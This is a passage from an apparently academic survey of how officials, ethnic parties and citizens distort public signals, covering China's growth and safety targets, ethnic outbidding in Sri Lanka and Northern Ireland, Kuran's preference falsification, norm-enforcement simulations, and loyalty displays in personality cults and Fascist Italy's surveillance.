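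The centre may know that leaders borrow to raise growth and subtract 5 points from every leader's figure. A leader who doesn't borrow then looks 5 points worse than he is, so they all borrow. The deputy who always adds 4 points faces the same incentive, but his distortion stays at 4 points. The borrower's distortion grows every year, because his superiors reward the rate of growth and each year's excess raises the base for the next. Only a limit on credit stops this runaway escalation.

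The limit on credit also matters in the latest version of the model. In *The Mandarin Model of Growth*, Song and Xiong (2024) argue that career incentives can spur growth when local governments face strict debt limits, but lead to short-termism, excessive debt and less private investment when those limits loosen. They estimate that these incentives produced half of China's growth before 2008, and that tighter control of local debt would have mattered more after that.

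The estimate of one half comes from simulating China without the incentives, so it depends on the model's accuracy. Brandt, an economist who commented on the paper, calls the identification of its key parameters critical and suggests other causes of the slowdown, such as the narrowing gap between China and richer countries. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, show that a standard growth model fits China reasonably well and that China's path closely resembles those of earlier East Asian successes. However, their model takes the rise in productivity as given, and local officials may have contributed to it. *Does performance competition impact China's leadership behaviour?* examines promotion competition more directly and finds that it had no significant effect on prefectures' spending and borrowing from 2000 to 2015.

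Officials can also overstate their results. *The Limits of Meritocracy* compares two measures of how well mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors' self-reported results predict who won promotion, but a measure that nobody had manipulated does not. The paper attributes this to a government that wants to promote able people but underestimates how hard their reports are to check. In the models of reputation, a superior expects her subordinates to exaggerate and allows for it. These superiors apparently allowed for too little exaggeration, so exaggerating could win posts as well as waste effort.

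### When the centre scores something else

If officials respond to whatever their superiors count, a new measure should quickly change their behaviour, and may change their reports as much as their work. In 2004 the central government began to give each province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths, including those at work. Exceeding a ceiling could harm officials' careers. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and rarely just above it.

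Suppose each province's ceiling is 500 accidental deaths and the true number varies by chance from year to year. Reports of 496 to 500 should then be about as common as reports of 501 to 505. If 30 provinces report a figure in the lower range and 3 in the upper one, officials have probably kept some deaths out of the count. The temptation is strongest just above the ceiling, since a province with 502 deaths need hide only two, while one with 600 would have to hide 100. This limits the overall distortion, but it makes the figures least reliable near the ceiling, where they decide officials' careers.

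Officials responded differently to air quality targets. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, used daily data from prefectures and found that the air became significantly worse once a prefecture was certain to meet its target for the year. Officials who care more about growth apparently let pollution rise as far as the target allows. The air tended to improve when the target was already out of reach, which a simple pass-or-fail target wouldn't explain. Officials may have been trying to miss the target by less.

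By 2025 most provinces no longer amplified the central government's growth target by much. The central target was about 5 per cent, and most provinces chose the same figure or one slightly above it. The central government's concern had shifted to what Chinese commentators call "involution", competition in which everyone spends more and nobody gets ahead. Regulations in force since August 2024 restrict the special tax breaks and subsidies that local governments use to lure firms from one another, and the government's work report of March 2025 promised further action against such competition. These rules make one way of competing harder but don't change the rewards, so officials who still expect growth to win them promotion have a reason to look for other ways to compete.

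## Outbidding among ethnic parties

While Chinese officials compete for the favour of their superiors, leaders of ethnic parties compete for the favour of the people they want to lead. An ethnic party seeks the votes of one language, religious or tribal group. Political scientists call the competition ethnic outbidding when each leader tries to look like a tougher defender of the group than his rivals. The voters act as the superior, since they decide who gets the post and often can't tell whether a leader means what he says. But unlike a ruler whom subordinates can flatter in person, voters have no single wish for leaders to guess, and campaigning can change what they want. Much of the harm also falls on other groups, whose votes the rivals don't need.

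### Why vagueness works until somebody is clear

Rabushka and Shepsle (1972), in *Politics in Plural Societies*, made the classic argument that outbidding destabilises democracy where ethnic loyalties dominate politics. They assume that members of a group agree on ethnic policy, that different groups want opposite policies, and that everyone sees the conflict the same way. They also assume that people feel so strongly that compromise seems little better than defeat.

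Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people speak one language and 30 per cent another. Each group values having its own language as the only official one at 10, equal status for both at 3, and having only the other language at 0. A party that promises equal status offers everyone 3. If it instead uses a vague slogan, and each group sees an even chance that its own language will win outright, it offers everyone an expected value of 5. Rabushka and Shepsle treat such a slogan as a lottery between policies. A multi-ethnic party therefore does better with the vague slogan than with a promise of equal status, until a rival promises to make the majority's language the only official one. That promise is worth 10 to 70 per cent of the voters, and the multi-ethnic party can't match it without losing the minority.

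Their main example is Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where about 70 per cent of the people were Sinhalese and most of the rest were Tamils. In the early 1950s all the major parties endorsed "swabhasha", the use of local languages instead of English in government. Sinhalese voters could take this to mean Sinhalese alone, and Tamils could take it to mean both languages. Before the 1956 election S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike promised to make Sinhalese the sole official language within 48 hours. The governing United National Party (UNP) adopted the same policy after he did, but wanted two to three years to carry it out. His coalition won 51 of the 95 seats, and the UNP kept 8.

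Bandaranaike then found it hard to moderate his position. Extremists in his coalition made him drop a plan to allow some use of Tamil. When he later made a pact with the main Tamil party to permit it in the north and east, uncompromising Sinhalese denounced the pact, and hundreds of people died in riots. Rabushka and Shepsle think a compromise law he passed afterwards probably led to his assassination in 1959.

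The pressure varied over time, however. The next table shows the seats won by the UNP and by the Bandaranaikes (his widow took over after his death). The Bandaranaike figures cover the whole coalition in 1956 and 1965, but only their own party in 1960 and 1970.

| Election | Dominant issue | UNP | Bandaranaikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Language | 8 | 51 (coalition) |
| July 1960 | Language | 30 | 75 (party alone) |
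| 1965 | Economy and government conduct | 66 | 55 (coalition) |
| 1970 | Ethnicity | 17 | 90 (party alone) |

Rabushka and Shepsle conclude that extreme positions win when ethnicity is salient, and that opposition politicians try to make it salient. Suppose a voter is 2 points closer to Mrs Bandaranaike on language and 3 points closer to the UNP on the economy. She votes for Mrs Bandaranaike only if she gives language more than 60 per cent of the weight. Rabushka and Shepsle's prediction that the next election would be decided by other issues was broadly right, since the UNP won a landslide in 1977 after years of economic hardship. But seats are a poor measure of voters' preferences. In 1970 the UNP won slightly more votes but fewer seats than Mrs Bandaranaike's party, which had an electoral pact with two left-wing parties.

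In this model, politicians offer the majority only what it already wants. Their distortion is therefore zero by the definition used for the tax office, however much the minority suffers. The model explains why a multi-ethnic coalition collapses, but not why rivals would go further than their voters want.

### Flank parties and the middle of the group

Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), explained why the pressure comes mainly from inside the group. Where people vote by ethnicity, a party gains few votes from other groups by being moderate, but it can easily lose its own voters to a "flank party" that accuses it of selling them out. Suppose a party that shares power with the minority leads its main opponent in a constituency by 48 to 42 per cent. If a flank party with no chance of winning takes 7 points from it, the opponent wins by 42 to 41. The larger party therefore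 has a reason to harden its line even though the flank party will never govern.

Horowitz also found an exception in Malaysia, where a multi-ethnic coalition survived despite having flank parties on both sides. It survived partly because its Malay and Chinese partners could each deliver votes to the other's candidates, so moderation won votes as well as losing them.

Suppose two parties compete for the votes of a group whose members are spread equally over positions 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale of harshness toward another group, and each member votes for the nearer party. If one party stands at 7 and the other at 6, the second wins the voters at 4, 5 and 6, who are a majority. Both parties therefore end up at 6, the position of the median voter, who has equal numbers of members on either side. If both had started at 4 because they once courted the other group too, they would have hardened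 to 5 and then to 6. Neither would gain by moving on to 7, although an observer of the earlier moves might have expected it.

### What takes rivals past the middle

Moderates may stop voting. If those at 4 and 5 stay at home, perhaps because their neighbours call them traitors, the median of the remaining voters is 7, and both parties move there. Dropout alone can't move the parties past 8, because no voter wants to go further.

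Voters' preferences may also shift, since a campaign and the other group's reaction to it can both make people harsher. Rabushka and Shepsle report that after 1956 Tamil constituencies elected only candidates from exclusively Tamil parties, and that the main Tamil leader came to see autonomy as the only way to preserve his community. If each campaign and the backlash to it move every voter up by 1 point, the parties follow the median from 6 to 7, 8 and 9. If the first shift is 1 point and each later one is half as large as the last, the parties level off near 8.

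Fear can make moderate people choose harsh leaders without changing what they want. Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast argued in *The Rationality of Fear* (1999) that a leader who is about to lose power may provoke conflict, because his own people can't tell who started it. Suppose a voter loses 5 in trade and safety under a hardliner, whatever the other group intends. Under a moderate, she loses nothing if the other group is peaceful and 100 if it is planning an attack. She should choose the hardliner if the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent.

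At first the voter thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the other group is hostile, so she prefers the moderate. Then there are clashes at the border. These would certainly happen if the other group were hostile, but if it were peaceful, a leader on her own side would still provoke them half the time. Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 7.7 per cent, and she switches. The other group is still more than 92 per cent likely to be peaceful, and she would prefer the moderate if she knew that it was. This counts as distortion, because the leader has exploited the fact that she can't see whether the clashes were provoked.

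### Overshooting to look loyal

Voters may also distrust their own leaders. In Ceylon both main parties promised to make Sinhalese the only official language, but Rabushka and Shepsle attribute the UNP's defeat partly to doubts about its sincerity. Bandaranaike had left the cabinet in 1951, which voters could see as evidence that he meant his promise. A politician without such a record may have to prove his sincerity through policy.

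*A Political Theory of Populism* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2013) models this kind of proof. Its voters fear that politicians secretly serve a rich elite, so honest politicians choose economic policies to the left of the median voter to show that they don't. In an ethnic party, the equivalent fear is that a leader will sell out to the other group, and leaders show their loyalty by taking a harsher line than the voters want. Stephen Morris's fair advisers avoid the steep rise for a similar reason.

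Suppose the median voter and a loyal leader both want a policy of 6, a disloyal leader secretly wants 2, and half of all politicians are disloyal. Voters observe a leader's policy with an error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. They then either re-elect him for a last term, in which he can do as he likes, or replace him with another politician, who may be of either kind. Holding office for that term is worth 8 to any leader, and each also loses the square of the distance between the policy in force and the one he wants. A loyal leader who loses office has an even chance of a disloyal successor, who would set 2 and give him a loss of 16, so his expected loss is 8. Re-election avoids that loss and gives him the 8 from office, so it is worth 16 to him.

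In equilibrium, voters re-elect any leader whose policy looks harsher than about 5. For a loyal leader, another point of harshness raises the chance of re-election by about 12 percentage points, which adds almost 2 to his payoff. Above 6, each further point also lowers his payoff by about twice his distance from 6, so he stops just short of 7. A disloyal leader has the same incentive and sets a policy of about 3 instead of 2. Voters re-elect 84 per cent of loyal leaders and 16 per cent of disloyal ones.

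If holding office is worth 24 instead of 8, a loyal leader chooses a policy of almost 8. The share of disloyal politicians matters less in this example. He chooses about 6.8 if a quarter are disloyal, and 7.1 if three quarters are, because he then has more to fear from his successor. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the overshoot grows with the value of office, with the share of disloyal politicians, and with the gap between what honest and captured politicians want. It is largest when voters have moderately good information. If they see almost nothing, a leader's record hardly counts, and if they see almost everything, they learn nothing new from a little extra harshness.

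The voters don't lose overall in the example. A loyal leader gives them 7 when they want 6, but a disloyal one gives them 3 instead of 2. If their loss is also the square of the distance between the policy and the one they want, their average loss in the first term falls from 8 to about 5. The extra harshness hurts the minority in either case.

### Tougher parties with softer policies

Northern Ireland looks at first like a clear case of outbidding. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 required unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, to share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. In 2003 the Democratic Unionist Party overtook the more moderate Ulster Unionists, and among nationalists Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP).

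Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that this was not simple outbidding, because both winning parties had become more moderate. In their account, people voted for "ethnic tribune" parties, which they trusted to defend their group most firmly while still sharing power. *Does Moderation Pay in a Consociational Democracy?*, which draws on interviews with key players, similarly concludes that Sinn Féin outflanked the SDLP by presenting itself as the more robust representative of nationalists while softening its message and helping to run the institutions.

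Bargaining gives voters a reason to choose a party tougher than they are. Suppose one group wants 6, the other wants 2, and talks end halfway between their negotiators' demands. If both groups send people who share their views, the result is 4. If the first group instead sends someone who demands 10, it gets the 6 it wants. Its voters have then chosen a harsher party although their own views haven't changed. If the other group answers with a negotiator who demands −6, to bring the result back to 2, the first has to send someone who demands 18, and so on until the talks collapse. In Northern Ireland a collapse hurt both of the tougher parties, because neither could govern without the other's bloc. They entered government together in 2007.

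Later research suggests that voters follow the parties' lead. *Evolution of Party Policy and Cleavage Voting under Power-Sharing in Northern Ireland* reports that people's votes depend little on their economic or social views, and favours this "top-down" interpretation. If that is right, the median voter's position constrains parties only weakly, and leaders can move voters toward moderation as well as away from it. Murtagh and McCulloch (2021), in *Parties in Northern Ireland reach out beyond their core base*, found from interviews that parties court people outside their own group when conditions are stable, but fall back on that group in uncertain times. This fits the fear model, in which a small rise in perceived danger is enough to change a moderate person's vote.

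### More than one way to divide the voters

Kanchan Chandra argued in 2005 that outbidding theory goes wrong by giving each person a single, fixed ethnic identity. People in India belong to castes, religions, tribes and language groups, and ethnic parties there often began by outbidding one another and later moved toward the centre. Suppose that of every 100 voters in a state, 70 speak the main language, including 30 from lower castes, and 30 do not, including 25 from lower castes. A politician who is losing the contest to defend the main language can instead appeal to the 55 lower-caste voters, who are a majority across the two language groups.

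Chandra concluded that institutions that restrict ethnic politics to one dimension make democracy less stable. But parties that move to the centre do not always stay there. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, softened its programme in the 1990s to win allies. It won parliamentary majorities of its own in 2014 and 2019, and ended Kashmir's special autonomy in 2019.

Christina Zuber's work on Serbia treats outbidding as one of several strategies, since an ethnic party can also moderate its demands or leave them unchanged. She argues that outbidding requires that voters rarely cross ethnic lines and that opinion within the group is closer to polarised than to bell-shaped. Polarisation matters if voters ignore any party more than 1 point from their own position. Suppose ten voters are spread over the scale from 4 to 8. If there are 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 voters at the five positions,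 a party at 6 can reach eight of them and has no reason to move. If there are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4, it can reach only three at 6 but six at 7.

### Competing through violence

Armed groups that claim to represent the same people may also compete this way. Mia Bloom argued in 2004 that Palestinian groups used suicide bombings to win public support from one another. Most Palestinians had opposed such attacks in the late 1990s, but a majority supported them after the uprising that began in 2000. According to Bloom, this made bombing a way to gain "market share", and groups that had avoided it took it up. Her argument depends on public opinion as well as on the number of rival groups, since a group loses support when it carries out attacks that people condemn.

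Statistical tests across countries have produced mixed results. Erica Chenoweth, who studied 119 countries from 1975 to 1997, linked terrorism in democracies to competition between groups. Michael Findley and Joseph Young found little evidence in 2012 that more rival groups in a conflict mean more terrorism. Justin Conrad and Kevin Greene found in 2015 that competition leads groups to carry out more severe attacks.

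All these results could come from the same mechanism, a Tullock contest. As in the promotion contests, ten equal rivals spend more in total than two, but each spends less. If spending stands for attacks, adding groups makes the country more violent even though each group attacks less. If one of two groups gains three times as much support from each attack as the other, each spends 18.75 on a prize of 100, compared with 25 if they were equal. Both spend less because the weaker group is less likely to win and the stronger one can win with less effort.

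In *Tug of War*, Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tested this kind of asymmetry with a structural model, which infers the rivals' costs and benefits from their behaviour. They fitted it to attacks by Hamas and Fatah and to Palestinian opinion polls. Competition from Hamas made Fatah use more terrorism, but competition from Fatah could make Hamas use less. Fatah's attacks won support more effectively, so making Fatah still more capable would have reduced violence on both sides, while making Hamas more capable would have increased it.

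## Public conformity that hides private dissent

Leaders who outbid one another respond to the views their followers state, but people may also hide their views from neighbours, colleagues and pollsters. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. Unlike people in an informational cascade, those who falsify their preferences still privately disagree with the others. The pressure often comes from peers, and it can lead a group to support something that few of its members want.

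### Honesty against reputation

In Kuran's (1989) *Sparks and prairie fires*, everyone outside the political leadership has to side in public with either the government or the opposition. Each person weighs both reputation, which is higher when the side he supports already has more public support, and integrity, which is higher when that side is closer to his private view. Kuran leaves out the effect on who governs, because one person's choice hardly changes that.

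Suppose that supporting a side is worth 10 times its share of public support, and that honesty is worth up to 8, depending on how closely a person's public choice matches his private view. A shopkeeper who privately leans three quarters of the way toward the opposition gets 6 for honesty if he supports it and 2 if he supports the government. When 10 per cent of people openly oppose the government, supporting it gives him 9 + 2 = 11 and opposing it gives him 1 + 6 = 7, so he supports it. At 30 per cent, his threshold, both choices give him 9, and he joins the opposition once it grows beyond that. Someone who leans only halfway has a threshold of 50 per cent.

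Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution assumes that people join whichever side rewards them better and place no value on integrity. Kuran objects that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978 and 1979, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. If people value integrity, those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly would stay longest.

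The two sides may not punish their critics equally. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the tax office want a steep rise and 80 want a modest one. The 20 snub anyone who speaks for the modest rise, and each snub lowers the speaker's utility by 0.3. The 80 snub nobody, and the value they place on speaking honestly is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Being snubbed by all 20 would lower their utility by 6, so the 48 who value honesty at less than 6 say they want the steep rise. As a result, 68 per cent of the office publicly supports what 20 per cent want. If the 80 snubbed as readily as the 20, switching to the steep rise would lower each one's utility by about 24, and none would do it.

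### Calm and revolt in the same group

Small changes in thresholds can have very large effects. Kuran illustrated this with a group of ten people, each of whom joins the opposition once its share of the group reaches his threshold. The third row of the table is a variant added for comparison.

| Threshold of person (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
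| At first | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Second person changes | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Variant | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In a group of ten, only the first person opposes the government at first, and everyone else needs at least 20 per cent of the group to be in opposition before joining him. Then the second person has a bad encounter with the police, and his threshold falls from 20 per cent to 10. He joins, which raises the opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30 per cent, and so on until 90 per cent are in open opposition, even though the second person is the only one of the nine whose threshold changed.

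In the variant, the third person joins only once the opposition reaches 30 per cent, so it stops at 20 per cent. Before the second person's threshold changed, each group had one open dissident in ten, so counting dissidents could not have shown which group was about to revolt. The revolt is also hard to undo. If the second person's threshold went back to 20 per cent, he and everyone else who had joined would stay in the opposition, because it would already include 90 per cent of the group.

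Even the people best placed to foresee the Iranian revolution did not. Kuran reports that the CIA concluded in a September 1977 study, 16 months before the monarchy ended, that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran also suggests that leaders of new revolutionary regimes persecute even people who risked their lives for the revolution because those leaders remember how quickly support for the last government vanished.

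Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of an uprising. The governments also kept information about public opinion secret. For example, every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

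Surprise is consistent with Kuran's theory, but also with others. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, notes that both Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the uprisings of 1989 by how little people knew in authoritarian states. Early protesters may reveal how many people are discontented, but they may also reveal what the state is like. Thresholds are very hard to measure because people hide them before an uprising, and afterwards they have good reason to claim that they always opposed the old regime.

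### Conforming to avoid suspicion

In Kuran's model people are penalized for the side they take, whereas in Douglas Bernheim's 1994 theory of conformity they are penalized for what others infer about their character. People want esteem, which depends on their private tastes, and others can only infer those tastes from their actions. If esteem matters enough, people with a range of moderate tastes all choose the same action, because even a small departure would make them look like extremists. Only people whose tastes are far from the norm refuse to conform. This explains why an office might treat a colleague who proposes 9 instead of 10 as if he had proposed 5.

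### Enforcement as proof of sincerity

People may obey an unpopular rule because others punish those who break it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, suggest that opponents of the rule join in the punishing to look sincere. True believers despise people who comply only to be accepted, so people who comply for that reason worry about exposure. Criticising someone else is an easy way for them to look like believers. In a witch hunt, for example, the accused could save themselves by naming others.

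Centola and colleagues tested this idea in a computer simulation of 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always obey the rule. The rest oppose it with a strength of conviction spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. Each person follows these rules:

- An opponent obeys if the share of his neighbours who enforce the rule, minus the share who enforce the opposite, is greater than his conviction.
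- He also enforces the rule himself if that difference exceeds his conviction by more than 0.125, which is the cost of enforcing.
- A believer enforces the rule if more than an eighth of his neighbours break it.

Opponents who care enough and see enough people obeying the rule can also press their neighbours to break it. At the start, everyone acts on their private view and nobody enforces anything.

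Suppose three believers stand in a row and start to enforce the rule because nearly all their neighbours break it. The people directly in front of and behind the middle believer each have eight neighbours, including all three believers, so three eighths (0.375) of their neighbours are now enforcing. This is enough to make an opponent enforce the rule if his conviction is below 0.25, which is true of about two thirds of opponents. If both give in, four more people have three enforcers among their neighbours, and the rule spreads outward. The believers stop enforcing once everyone around them obeys, and the opponents maintain the rule without them.

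### Which networks let a few believers win

The outcome depends on who can see whom. When everyone in the simulation observes everyone else, five believers make up half a per cent of what each person sees, and nobody gives in. The rule then spreads only if believers make up about a third of the population. When people see only their neighbours, the rule still fails if the five believers are scattered at random, but it almost always spreads if they live next to one another. Adding an equal number of opponents with unshakeable convictions does not stop it.

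A rule can spread less when more people believe in it, because believers enforce it only when they see people breaking it. If 90 per cent of the population believes in the rule, they rarely enforce it, and the few opponents can break it freely. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers could spread a rule that 500 could not. The exception is a population in which believers and opponents live in separate blocks. Believers on the border still see many people breaking the rule, so they keep enforcing it and the rule spreads from there.

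Long-distance ties also make it harder for the rule to spread, although they help rumours and diseases to do so. Centola and colleagues replaced some ties between neighbours with ties to people chosen at random. Replacing up to 1 per cent made little difference, but above 10 per cent the rule never spread. Two people near each other on the grid may have three neighbours in common, who together can put enough pressure on someone to make him enforce the rule. With random ties, they may share only one, which is too few.

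Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. Opponents support the rule because the few people they can see are unusually strict. If they could see more people, they would learn how unpopular the rule is. This suggests that, in an office, a small closed team is more likely to take up a zealot's cause than a department whose members also work with people elsewhere.

Small groups can also make people better informed about each other's private views. Centola and colleagues cite a study by Kitts of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, whose members overestimated support for dietary rules that they enforced in public and broke in private. Where contact was more local, members judged this support more accurately, because they were more likely to admit to close friends that they broke the rules. Centola and colleagues' model does not include such private admissions.

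The rule can collapse because some of its opponents come to believe in it. In one version of the simulation, people who enforced the rule for long enough came to believe in it. By round 80, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the rule. The opponents with the weakest convictions converted first, and since they no longer had anything to hide, they stopped enforcing. This reduced the pressure on the others, and the rule collapsed around round 560. By round 600, two thirds of the population refused to obey it. It did not recover, because the people the original believers could once have pressed into enforcing it now obeyed it willingly.

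### Evidence that people enforce what they reject

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people showed false compliance when they agreed with a group judgment they knew was wrong, but they did not do so when they could answer anonymously. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy looked for false enforcement in laboratory experiments published in 2009, including one with a wine tasting and one in which participants evaluated an academic text. In both, people who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the lone dissenter.

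In a third study, Willer and his co-authors found that observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support. The simulation depends on this, because criticising others would be pointless if it convinced nobody. However, laboratory participants risk little, and the experiments don't show how far false enforcement spreads through a real community.

Falsification is harder to measure in an authoritarian state, where even an anonymous survey may not feel safe. In a 2016 article, Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang used survey answers from Shanghai around the time of a 2006 purge, when the Communist Party removed the city's leader, Chen Liangyu, over a corruption scandal. They concluded that falsification was strongest among people who had access to other sources of information but were vulnerable to political punishment. These people had reason to doubt the official account and to hide their doubts.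 More praise for the government after a purge would not by itself prove falsification, since some people may sincerely approve of action against corruption.

### How many conform and how far they go

These models explain how many people will support a position in public, but not why the position would become more extreme. Kuran assumes that each party's programme is fixed, and Centola and colleagues' simulated people can only obey or break a single rule. A cascade can therefore raise support for a rule from 10 to 90 per cent, but each person still goes only as far as the rule requires.

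The rule would become stricter if enforcers gained from asking for more. Suppose everyone in the tax office scorns colleagues who propose a rise below 10 per cent. Because clerks who oppose the policy do this too, scorn no longer shows who believes in it. A clerk who hopes to win promotion by looking more committed than the others may start to scorn anything below 11. If they copy him, he has to move to 12 to stand out. But if the clerks want only to avoid suspicion, none of them gains by being first to demand 11, and the rule can stay at 10 as long as they all enforce it.

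## Displays of loyalty, purges and repression

In the tax office, scorn for anyone who proposes less than 10 per cent soon stops proving loyalty, because every clerk can easily express it. A subordinate who wants to stand out needs a display that a disloyal person would be unwilling to make. Officials under authoritarian rulers have used newspaper praise, surveillance and grain seizures for this purpose, so the display may harm other people far more than it harms the official.

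### The price of praise

Public praise can separate loyal from disloyal officials, as excess harshness did in the tax office. With the same figures (a post worth 10, and a cost per unit of 1 to the loyal and 2 to the disloyal), the loyal can set themselves apart with slightly more than 5 units of praise. If disloyal officials learn to flatter at a cost of 1.25 per unit, they will offer up to 8 units to get the post. The loyal then have to offer more than 8, which leaves them less than 2 of the post's value. If the cost of flattery is the same for both groups, no amount of praise separates them.

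Nobody will put more effort into a display than the post is worth, but the amount of praise can still grow without limit. Suppose practice reduces the effort needed for each unit of praise by 20 per cent a year, for loyal and disloyal officials alike. The display that separates them then has to grow by a quarter every year, from 5 units to 6.25, then 7.8, and almost 47 after ten years, while the loyal official's total effort stays at 5. Only something outside the example, such as a ruler who tires of the praise, would stop the growth.

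The political scientist Xavier Márquez writes of "flattery inflation", in which a form of flattery loses its value once opportunistic or frightened people copy it. Flatterers in Syria eventually called President Hafez al-Assad the country's "premier pharmacist". *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015) starts from the problem that repression makes people lie, so a dictator can't easily tell how much support he has or whether his officials are telling him the truth. Márquez once thought a cult could not solve this problem, because opportunists would take part as eagerly as true believers.

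Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, argue that a cult can help a ruler sort officials. In their model, insincere praise is a psychological burden, but a lighter one for loyal people and for unscrupulous people, and a ruler may want these traits in different posts. Suppose the burden of each unit of praise is 2 for an official with neither trait, 1 for an official with one of them and 0.5 for an official with both. If a post in the secret police is worth 10, requiring slightly more than 10 units of praise attracts only officials who are both loyal and unscrupulous. Requiring 6 units wouldn't distinguish a loyal official with scruples from a disloyal one without them, since the burden would be 6 for both. The ruler could still place them well if they wanted different jobs, for example if the loyal official preferred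 propaganda and the disloyal one preferred the police.

Márquez, in *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), likes the model but doubts that it explains the best-known cults. Stalin's colleagues had already shown how ruthless they were, so he learned nothing new about that from their praise. Lin Biao, a leading promoter of the Mao cult, seems to have had no illusions about Mao in private, and Mao remained suspicious of him. Márquez thinks these cults did more to deter rivals from combining against the leader. Insincere praise would work as well as sincere praise for this, because someone who has just praised the leader in public would find it hard to recruit others to a plot against him.

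### Who praises the leader most

In the first example, loyal officials praise the ruler more than disloyal ones do. Evidence from China is mixed. Victor Shih studied provincial newspapers from 2000 to 2004 and found that provinces run by protégés of the party leader Jiang Zemin were more likely to echo his slogan, the "Three Represents". Shih concluded that Jiang's campaigns let him monitor his followers' loyalty. Zeng, in *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*, explains why echoing a leader's slogan is risky for an official. After Mao's death the party adopted norms against personality cults, so colleagues may despise an official who grovels in public. A rival faction is also unlikely to recruit him if his patron falls.

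Zeng studied 30 of the 31 provincial units from 2005 to 2012 and found the opposite. Protégés of Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, were less likely than other officials to echo Hu's "Scientific Outlook of Development", and Jiang's old associates from Shanghai were less likely to echo either leader's slogan. Zeng suggests that known followers can show loyalty in other ways, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting his family's businesses. Officials without connections have fewer chances to win the leader's favour, so on this view he uses a campaign to recruit new followers, not to test old ones.

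Both findings may be right. Jiang became leader suddenly after the protests of 1989 and had no power base, while nobody seriously challenged Hu's position, so Jiang had more reason to keep checking his followers. But the two studies cover different leaders, years and slogans, so it is hard to say what caused the change. A newspaper's wording also measures a provincial leader's zeal only indirectly. Mittelstaedt (2023), in *Party-Building through Ideological Campaigns under Xi Jinping*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on loyalty tests. He counts one ideological campaign under Jiang, two under Hu and five under Xi Jinping between 2013 and 2021, and argues that Xi's campaigns serve to tie members to the party centre and crowd out competing ideas.

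### Surveillance as proof of loyalty

Officials can also prove their loyalty by carrying out policies that a disloyal person would dislike. Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2026), in *Feather-handed Fascists*, model two kinds of officials. Partisans have a record that puts their loyalty beyond doubt, while non-partisans may or may not be loyal. The regime rewards the same work more generously if it believes the official is loyal.

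Suppose each surveillance file earns a provincial governor 1 unit of favour if the ministry believes he is loyal and half a unit if it doesn't. Each file takes more effort to open than the last. That effort, measured in units of favour, reaches 1 at the 30th file for a loyal governor and at the 20th for a disloyal one, who dislikes the work. A partisan, whose loyalty is already known, therefore opens 30 files. A governor whom the ministry knows to be disloyal opens 10, but he would open up to 37 if that made him look loyal. A loyal non-partisan therefore has to open 38 to prove himself, and he opens the last eight only to distinguish himself from disloyal colleagues. Non-partisans open more files on average than partisans as long as fewer than two in seven of them are disloyal.

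Grau-Vilalta and colleagues tested this idea on Fascist Italy from 1922 to 1940. They linked the biographies of all 415 prefects, the regime's chief representatives in the provinces, to almost 100,000 surveillance files on political suspects, and compared the same province under different kinds of prefect. Prefects who had joined the Fascist Party before it took power in October 1922 opened 18 to 22 per cent fewer files than non-partisan prefects. Provinces averaged just over 30 new files a year.

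The pattern of targets also fits the model. Non-partisans concentrated on working-class people, whom the regime saw as its most likely opponents. *Feather-Handed Fascists* (Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo 2025), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, estimates that files on people in low-skilled jobs accounted for the whole gap between early party members and the rest. It also estimates that an additional file improved an early member's chance of staying in office about six times as much as anyone else's, as one would expect if the regime already trusted early members and needed less proof from them.

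A low count of files doesn't prove that a prefect was mild. Opponents may have gone underground when a notorious Fascist arrived, leaving fewer people to put on file, and Grau-Vilalta and colleagues found limited evidence for this. Prefects may also have gathered information without opening files, and they had many other duties that the study doesn't measure.

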